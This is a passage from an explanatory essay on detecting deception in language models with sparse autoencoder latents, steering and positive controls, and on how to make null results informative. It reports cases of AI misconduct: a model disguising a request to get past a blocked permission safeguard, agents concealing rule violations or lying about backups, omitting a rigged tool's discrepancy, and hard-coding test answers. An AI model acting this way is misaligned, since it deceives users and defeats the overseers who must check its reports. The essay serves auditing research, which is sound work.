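Even the one hit is doubtful, because the game's instructions are full of hidden roles and secret loyalties. A latent for secrecy could be active whether or not the speech was false. DeLeeuw and colleagues list additional control conditions as future work. The most useful control would be honest speeches from the same game.

The four latents may also have been silent for a good reason. The prompt tells the model to play "ruthlessly to win", so the model may represent its speech as a move in a game instead of an attempt to mislead anyone. If so, a latent for real deception should not activate. The researchers accept that the instruction primes competitive behaviour, so they cannot make claims about spontaneous deception.

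They found that most of these latents were also inactive on a second set of examples, in which a simulated stockbroker hides its use of insider information from its managers without being told to. But GPT-4 played the broker, in an earlier experiment by Scheurer and colleagues, so Gemma was processing another model's lie, which may produce different activations from generating its own.

The labels are probably part of the problem, since a keyword search misses any latent with a misleading label. DeLeeuw and colleagues didn't rank latents by their effect on behaviour, as OpenAI's researchers did when searching for the persona latent, so their null result is better evidence about searching by label than about what the dictionary contains. They leave open whether the labels are wrong or the lying depends on a computation spread over many latents.

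### Turning the latents up and down

The team also tried to stop the lies by steering. They used an SAE for Llama 3.3 70B from Goodfire, an interpretability company, and a version of the game with snails and slugs in place of political parties. They adjusted more than 100 hand-picked latents whose labels concerned deception, concealment, identity and similar topics. The model still claimed to be a Snail when it was the leader of the Slugs, whether a latent for "tactical deception and misdirection methods" was at its minimum or its maximum.

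As a check on the method, the researchers also turned down a latent for bananas, and the model stopped mentioning them. This shows that the steering tool can have an effect, but not that it can remove a strategy, which may be much harder to suppress than a topic. The null result is also weaker than the number of latents suggests, because the researchers mostly adjusted them one at a time, which can't reveal redundant routes to the same behavior.

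An appendix to the paper describes three exceptions. Suppressing three latents together occasionally prevented the lie but badly damaged the model's coherence. Turning up a latent for "articles and linking words in formal declarations" produced admissions of guilt that read like public apologies. A latent for "people falling for deception or trickery" could make the model lie on prompts it otherwise answered honestly.

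The effect of suppressing all three latents together could mean that they were redundant routes to the lie, or that the edit broke the model in general. DeLeeuw and colleagues raise a version of the second explanation, that latents involved in lying may be so entangled with the ability to play the game that nobody can remove one without the other.

Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, give another reason for caution about null results from steering. They tried to reproduce the main claims of *Scaling Monosemanticity* with open SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B. They counted a latent as interpretable only if it responded reliably to a concept in the input and changing the latent also changed that concept in the output.

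They did reproduce basic extraction and steering. But the effect of steering depended heavily on the layer, the strength of the edit and the context, and latents with similar themes were hard to tell apart. A latent that has no effect at one layer and strength may therefore have one at another, so one failed steering attempt is weak evidence that the latent is irrelevant.

Ronge and colleagues had no access to Claude 3 Sonnet, so they had to assume that similar models learn similar features. An SAE for a smaller public model could be worse than Anthropic's, and their test can't refute particular findings about Sonnet. For most investigators, though, the public SAEs are the ones that matter. Ronge and colleagues conclude that safety research should shift from interpreting internal representations to predicting and controlling outputs. That seems too strong a lesson to draw from one 8-billion-parameter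 model, but it fits AuditBench's finding that its auditor did best with outside tools.

### Comparing lies with honest answers

DeLeeuw and colleagues had more success when they ignored the latents' labels. They gave a Llama 70B model 149 prompts about insider trading and sorted the responses into those that made the trade, those that found the trade but did not make it, and refusals. They looked for the latents whose average values differed most between trades and refusals. Plots of all the latent values showed separate clusters for trades and refusals, both for this model and for an 8B version.

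The paper describes this result as separating deceptive responses from compliant ones, which goes beyond the evidence. In the 8B dictionary, the leading latents concerned quantity fields in structured data, securities regulation, financial transactions and code for executing trades. A model that openly places an illegal trade would activate the same latents as one that lies about it. The dictionary separated trading from refusing to trade, and the experiment did not compare honest accounts of a trade with dishonest ones.

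*43 SAE Features Differentiate Concealment from Confession* applies a public SAE to an open model that Anthropic trained to be deceptive, and compares answers in which the model conceals its behaviour with answers in which it confesses. Forty-three latents differed significantly, even after a strict correction for testing many latents at once. The difference also appeared in independent releases of the data.

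The effect disappeared when the researcher averaged each latent over the whole conversation instead of only the model's answer, much as averaging reconstruction error over a transcript can hide one badly reconstructed token. A comparison with the base model showed that deceptive training had created some of the 43 latents' responses, while others reflected existing language patterns that the training had amplified. Latents that reflect these existing patterns might also respond to evasive wording in an honest answer.

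### Drawing a conclusion from a silent latent

MIND, the robot-monitoring system mentioned earlier, uses inactive latents as part of its explanations. When a robot's gripper closes short of a bowl, the network may have misjudged the bowl's position or decided to close too soon. If the "gripper about to close" latent is active and the "gripper near bowl" latent is inactive, MIND reports an early decision to close.

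That inference is safer than a similar one about deception, because the robot's position is a recorded fact. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* describes MIND, which uses such facts to name latents. MIND accepts a name only if the concept is true nearly every time the latent is active, and if the latent is active in a minimum share of the concept's cases. It then repeats both checks on episodes not used in the naming. The named latents detected failures as well as the raw activations did. For one of the three robot policies tested, they had an AUROC of 0.991 against 0.988 for the raw activations, with half the false alarms.

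A good failure detector can still give a wrong reason for the failure. The minimum share of cases is meant to exclude chance matches, so a latent can meet it and still miss many cases. If the "near bowl" latent were active in only 60% of the cases where the gripper is near the bowl, its inactivity would only weakly support MIND's diagnosis. MIND's builders can measure that share directly, but nobody can yet do so for a latent labelled "concealment".

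### Deployed models

Developers also use latents to examine real misbehaviour, usually in unreleased versions of a model. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* (April 2026) describes how an earlier version of the model tried to launch a process with elevated permissions. When a safeguard blocked it, the model acknowledged that the block was appropriate, then tried to get past it by disguising the request. In this and similar episodes, latents associated with concealment, strategic manipulation and avoiding suspicion were active alongside the relevant reasoning. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model was aware its actions were deceptive, even where its written reasoning was ambiguous.

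The conclusion is plausible, since several related latents were active at the right moment and the behaviour looks like concealment. But it depends on the latents' labels, and a latent labelled as concealment might respond to the text of any disguised command, whoever wrote it. The activations also come from episodes that people had already identified as suspicious. To estimate detection power, Anthropic would also need to count the episodes in which people saw a cover-up but the latents were not active.

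An unofficial summary of the card, *White-Box Interpretability*, lists qualifications that bear on null results: the SAE may be too small to capture all the relevant features, the effect of a latent can change during later training, and the analyses used early versions of the model. The summary also reports that steering with some latents related to wrongdoing made a destructive action more likely at moderate strength but made the model refuse at high strength. Somewhere between the two, the effect must pass through zero, and an investigator who tested that strength would find that the latent did nothing. These details are second-hand and need checking against the card itself.

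In one case, investigators later found the cause. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied to English prompts in Russian or another language. NLA descriptions mentioned the eventual language long before the model used it, and in one transcript they referred to Russian before anything in the prompt had hinted at it. The descriptions led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to guess that some training examples paired a translated prompt with an untranslated answer, and they then found such examples in the data.

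Another episode is closer to the deleted backups. Researchers gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem with the answer 491, a code tool rigged to return 492, and instructions to report results accurately. The model answered 491 and didn't mention that the tool had returned a different number. The NLA descriptions referred to deception and to an incorrect answer, but only on the token where the model gave its answer, not on earlier ones. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy and had not planned to deceive.

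Part of that conclusion rests on a null result, the lack of any mention of deception on the earlier tokens. Such a result may be weak evidence. In a test of whether Opus 4.6 would blackmail an engineer, the model sometimes wrote that it suspected a test. The researchers looked for this suspicion in NLA descriptions of 50 random tokens from each response, and found it less often than in the text itself. Random sampling explains some of the shortfall. If the relevant passage makes up 1% of a long response, 50 random tokens miss it about 60% of the time. But even the tokens next to the written suspicion had descriptions that didn't mention it.

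An attribution graph better supports the rigged-tool conclusion because it traced the answer to a competing cause. While reading the problem, the model had already computed a number ending in 91, and it relied on that number more than on the tool's result. This explains where 491 came from but not why the model didn't mention the disagreement, which is what would matter to a user.

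## How can an investigator make a null result informative?

Researchers knew that Claude Haiku 3.5 had a planted motive, so they could count how often auditors missed it. An investigator can do something similar for a single incident by running the planned search on transcripts in which the agent is known to have lied and counting the misses. The steps below follow the backups case, again with invented numbers.

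### Fixing the search in advance

"The agent deceived its user" is too vague to test, but a search could contradict the claim that the model represented the sentence "Your backups are untouched" as false while writing it. An investigator testing this claim would also know to look at the token before the message, its four words and the end-of-turn marker.

An investigator can choose the layer by training linear probes at several depths on a few labelled lies and picking the depth where the probe performs best. Guessing is risky because the hidden motive in Claude Haiku 3.5 showed up near the model's midpoint but not two-thirds of the way through.

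The search rule has to end in a yes or a no. For example, a latent might count as a hit if it meets three conditions:

- On one of the chosen tokens, its value is above the 99th percentile of its values in honest reports.
- It ranks among the top 50 latents by estimated effect on the message.
- Two readers, working separately from the passages that activate it, judge that it concerns falsehood or hiding.

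Without a written search rule, an investigator who keeps adjusting the search will eventually find a suspicious latent by chance, and one who hopes the agent was innocent can stop at the first search that finds nothing. A written rule also makes the miss count meaningful, because a success rate measured for one rule doesn't apply to another.

Some trial and error is unavoidable, so investigators should adjust the rule on some known cases and test it on others. *AuditBench* set aside 12 of its 56 models for adjusting its tools.

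The measurement should include the people who read the results. One group of AuditBench models had learned to hard-code the expected answers to impossible programming problems. Through the SAE tool, the auditing agent saw latents for the input and output formats of programming contests, but it asked generic questions about puzzles and coding and missed the behaviour. The search would have counted as a success if it had been scored by the number of active latents. In the backups case, the readers should get latents from lies and honest reports in random order, without knowing which is which.

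### Finding or making positive controls

The best positive controls are natural cases of the behaviour. Suppose the company's logs contain 30 earlier reports in which the agent wrote in its reasoning that a task had failed and that it would not tell the user. The investigators use 10 to adjust the rule and keep the other 20 for the test.

The controls should match the incident in format, length, language and tools, because a latent that works in one setting can fail in another, as the "living room" latent did in French.

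The company knows about the 20 natural cases only because the agent wrote down its intention, and a model that spells out a plan to hide something may represent it more strongly than one that doesn't. If the backups agent didn't write down such a plan, the success rate on these controls is probably higher than it would be on cases like the incident.

If the logs contain too few cases, the investigators can train a copy of the agent to lie. Researchers call such a deliberately altered model a model organism. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, argue that besides showing the behaviour, the copy should keep its general abilities, and its reasoning and activations on unrelated prompts should resemble the original's.

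They built copies of Llama 3.1 8B that gave biased answers to medical questions depending on the patient's gender, age or race. For each bias, they used 1,500 training questions with the trigger, such as a young patient, and 500 without it, so that the model would learn to be biased only when the trigger was present. In the backups case, the trigger would be that the agent has just broken one of the user's rules, and the contrasting transcripts would show it obeying. Without that contrast, the copy might learn to write "untouched" after every task instead of learning to conceal violations.

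The training method matters too. Copies that learned from pairs of preferred and rejected answers (direct preference optimisation, or DPO) kept more of the original's medical accuracy than copies that learned to imitate example answers. Averaging the trained weights with the original ones made the copies still more realistic:

$$W = (1-q)\,W_{\text{original}} + q\,W_{\text{trained}}$$

One copy with an age bias gave biased answers as often at *q* = 0.8 as at *q* = 1. At 0.6 and below, it gave them too rarely to count as a success.

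### Counting the misses

If the search has a miss rate *m* and the *n* controls are independent, the chance of no misses is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives the highest miss rate compatible with a perfect score at 95% confidence. For 60 controls it is 4.9%, close to the 5% given by the shortcut 3/*n*.

| Controls | Misses | Observed miss rate | Upper limit at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
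| 10 | 0 | 0% | 26% |
| 20 | 0 | 0% | 14% |
| 60 | 0 | 0% | 5% |
| 60 | 1 | 2% | 8% |
| 20 | 6 | 30% | 51% |

With six misses in 20, the best estimate of the search's power is 70%, but the true figure could be as low as 49%. At a 5% false-alarm rate, a null result on the incident would lower a 50% suspicion to 24% if the power is 70%, and to 35% if it is 49%. This is informative, but much less so than a null result from a search that had a perfect score on 60 controls.

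The limit for 60 controls assumes that the controls are independent. Suppose the investigators wrote ten variants of each of six scenarios, and the search either finds all ten variants of a scenario or misses them all. They then have only six independent controls, and finding every one is consistent with a miss rate of up to 39%.

Investigators need to measure the false-alarm rate separately, on honest reports in the same format. If the rule flags three of 60 honest reports, the estimated rate is 5%, with an upper limit of about 12%.

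### Do planted lies resemble natural ones?

Suppose the search finds all 60 lies told by the trained copy but misses six of the 20 natural ones. Pooling them would give a power of 92.5%, far above the 70% measured on natural lies. If the search were equally good at both kinds, all six misses would fall among the natural lies only about once in 7,800 times.

A gap like this is plausible, because training on a narrow subject can change a model's activations even on unrelated text. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), Minder, Dumas and colleagues compared 33 model organisms with the original models. The average difference between each pair's activations on the first few tokens of unrelated web text revealed the subject of the training. An auditing agent with access to these differences was more than twice as good at identifying the broad aim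 of the training as one that could only chat with the models.

Training a copy of the model to lie about backups might leave a trace of that subject on every token, so the search could detect the training instead of the lie. Investigators can check this by running the search on the copy's honest reports. If hits are as common there as on its lies, investigators can't use the planted controls to measure the search's power.

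Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and Fornasiere (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, used seven training techniques to plant behaviours in 61 small models. How easily interpretability tools could find the planted behaviour depended strongly on the technique, even after the researchers adjusted for how strongly each model showed the behaviour. Mixing the planted examples into a model's ordinary post-training often made the model harder to interpret than altering it afterwards did. Mixing is also closer to how a deployed model might acquire an unwanted behaviour.

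AuditBench found a similar dependence on training. Its auditing tools averaged a 51.3% success rate on models that had learned their behaviours from documents describing them, but 22.2% on models that had learned the same 14 behaviours from example conversations and then gone through a stronger form of training against confessing. An investigator could more than double the measured power by choosing the easier training method.

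More realistic copies aren't always harder to read. When Wang, Bau and Wallace retrained 80 models from an earlier project, the logit lens, which translates an activation directly into words, improved most on the models whose general abilities recovered most. Among their medical copies, race-biased ones with better medical accuracy revealed more about the bias, while gender-biased ones with better conversational ability revealed less. These are correlations across copies, so they don't show that realism caused these differences.

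The two groups also disagree about whether mixing other text into the training helps. Minder and colleagues found that mixing in unrelated text removed most of the trace, though it sometimes weakened the planted behaviour. Wang, Bau and Wallace found that mixing in chat data made a copy's written reasoning easier to tell apart from the original's in all six comparisons they ran. Their unmixed copies had almost no trace to remove, so it makes sense to measure the trace first and mix in other text only if there is one.

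On this evidence, a success rate from planted lies is more likely to be too high than too low. The investigators should report the rates for both planted and natural lies, and use the natural rate for the incident.

Even with natural controls, if the backups agent did lie, its lie may work differently inside the model from the 20 known ones. The investigators can reduce this doubt by including several kinds of lie, such as false claims, omissions and lies the user asked for, and reporting the results for each separately. If the search finds 18 of 20 false claims but only eight of 20 omissions, the average of 65% understates how well it finds false claims and overstates how well it finds omissions. The controls still cover only mechanisms that somebody has thought of. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge the same limit for their artificial activations, which may leave out something that real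 networks do.

### Adapting the dictionary to the incident

If a 30% miss rate is too high, the investigators can try to improve the dictionary before they search the incident transcript. The simplest way is to fine-tune it on similar transcripts, as Smith and colleagues recommend for chat.

However, fine-tuning changes the existing latents. *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting* reports that fully fine-tuning a dictionary for Qwen 2.5 7B on United Nations debates raised explained variance on such debates from about 69% to 85%, but lowered it on general web text from 72% to 52%. An investigator interested in one transcript may not mind the loss on web text, but the latents' old labels may no longer fit. Relabelling on text from the right field can be useful even when the latents haven't changed. Wang, Bau and Wallace relabelled their SAE's latents based on hospital records before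 using them to audit the medical models.

The paper's own method, SAE Boost, leaves the original dictionary alone and trains a second one on its reconstruction error *e*:

$$\hat{e} = D_2\,\sigma(W_2 x + b_2), \qquad x \approx \hat{x} + \hat{e}$$

The second encoder reads the whole activation *x* but is trained to reconstruct only the part that the first dictionary missed. In the experiments, it had 1,024 latents and added about five active latents per token.

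| Text | Explained variance, original dictionary | With the second dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 57.1% | 71.6% |
| Russian | 45.5% | 72.5% |
| UN debates | 69.3% | 77.4% |

Explained variance on general text changed by less than 1%. Some of the new latents had no close equivalent in the original dictionary. For example, one responded to oxygen in chemical contexts, while the three most similar original latents responded to numerical thresholds, people's names and phrases about risk.

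This method suits a feature that has no latent, or whose latent stays below its threshold, because the missing signal is then in the reconstruction error. It can't repair absorption, which may leave no error for the second dictionary to learn from.

It also needs a lot of text. The researchers used a billion tokens for each subject and found that second dictionaries trained on fewer than 100 million could reduce explained variance on general text by up to 31%. At 10,000 tokens per transcript, 100 million tokens is 10,000 transcripts. A company with a busy agent may have that many, but few will contain a lie to train the new latents on.

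*Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) gives some evidence that training a dictionary on text from a single field recovers features that a general dictionary misses. For Gemma 2 9B, dictionaries trained on clinical text had a smaller reconstruction error than the general Gemma Scope dictionaries, and less of that error was a linear function of the activation. Features without a latent tend to show up in the linear part of the error, so the clinical dictionaries had probably learned some that the general ones lacked.

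### Dictionaries for rare concepts

The training text needs more examples of a concept as rare as a false status report. *Decoding Dark Matter* describes a way to collect them, starting from a small sample. In the physics experiment, the researchers used 9,200 tokens of physics papers to search a large web collection for similar passages. They then fine-tuned a general dictionary for Gemma 2B on the 13.9 million tokens they retrieved. This dictionary covered many more of the rare physics words than one fine-tuned on the whole web collection.

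In the backups case, investigators could use a few false status reports as the seed. The retrieved text might include accounts of contractors who claimed to have finished work they never did, so the investigators wouldn't have to invent thousands of examples of lying agents.

The researchers also tested a tilted loss, which gives more weight to badly reconstructed examples:

$$\tilde{\mathcal{L}} = \frac{1}{t}\log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{\,t\,\mathcal{L}_i}\right)$$

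Suppose 99 tokens each have a loss of 1 and one rare token has a loss of 10. Ordinary training gives the rare token 1% of the weight. With *t* = 1, it gets *e*¹⁰/(99*e* + *e*¹⁰), or about 99%, so training strongly pushes the dictionary to learn whatever that token contains. A corrupted log line, which is also hard to reconstruct, would get the same weight. The researchers describe this as better recall in exchange for less precise control, and an investigator who depends on a null result should usually accept that trade.

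The researchers tested the specialised dictionaries (trained with the ordinary loss) on a classifier that guessed people's professions from their biographies and had learned to rely on gender. Removing gender-related latents raised accuracy on the worst-served group by 12.5%, and just five biographies had been enough to retrieve the dictionaries' training text. But the model was tiny, and the researchers chose which latents to remove using balanced, labelled data that an investigator wouldn't have.

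A dictionary trained on a small seed may learn the seed's style. Training repeatedly on the physics seed improved results on similar papers but worsened them on physics questions in another format. Retrieval by matching words also generalised worse than retrieval by meaning.

The danger is greater when the seed expresses the investigators' own suspicion. If one language model wrote both the seed and the controls, a latent for that model's style could be active on nearly all the controls, and the measured power would be high but meaningless. The controls should therefore come from different scenarios and, if possible, different writers. The incident transcript should also stay out of the training data, because the dictionary could learn a latent for the transcript's peculiarities that looks significant only because it is active there.

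In the backups case, the investigators train a second dictionary on the first one's error, using 20,000 ordinary transcripts from the same agent and none of the controls. With both dictionaries, the search misses three of the 20 natural lies instead of six. A linear probe misses five. When the investigators run both methods on every control, both miss the same two lies, and at least one raises a false alarm on five of 60 honest reports. Because they count these errors directly, they don't need to assume that the methods fail independently. Under that assumption, both methods would miss the same lie about 4% of the time, or less than one case in 20.

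### Writing up the null result

The investigators now run the search on the incident and find nothing. Their report might read as follows.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The search found no sign that the model represented "Your backups are untouched" as false while writing it. |
| Scope | One transcript, one layer and six tokens. The investigators did not search other layers or the agent's earlier steps. |
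| Measured power | The combined search missed 2 of 20 natural lies (upper limit 28% at 95% confidence) and none of 60 planted ones. It raised a false alarm on 5 of 60 honest reports. |
| Reconstruction error | On "untouched", the original dictionary's error was at the 99th percentile for web text and the 88th for this agent's honest reports. |
| Methods tried | The original dictionary alone, which missed 6 of the 20 natural lies; a second dictionary trained on its error; a linear probe. No method found anything in the incident. |
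| Effect on belief | A suspicion of 50% falls to about 10%, or to 24% if the miss rate is at its upper limit. |
| Still possible | A lie that works differently from the controls; a representation at another layer; a plan to mislead that the model formed earlier and no longer represented in the final message. |

The methods entry lists every search, including the weak first one, because readers need to know how many chances the investigators had to find something or to stop.

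A company could summarise these results as "no deception feature was found", but that would be just as true if someone had spent a minute searching the labels of a small dictionary trained on web text. A manager who began at 80% can work out from the table that she should still be at about 30%, which she couldn't do from the summary alone.
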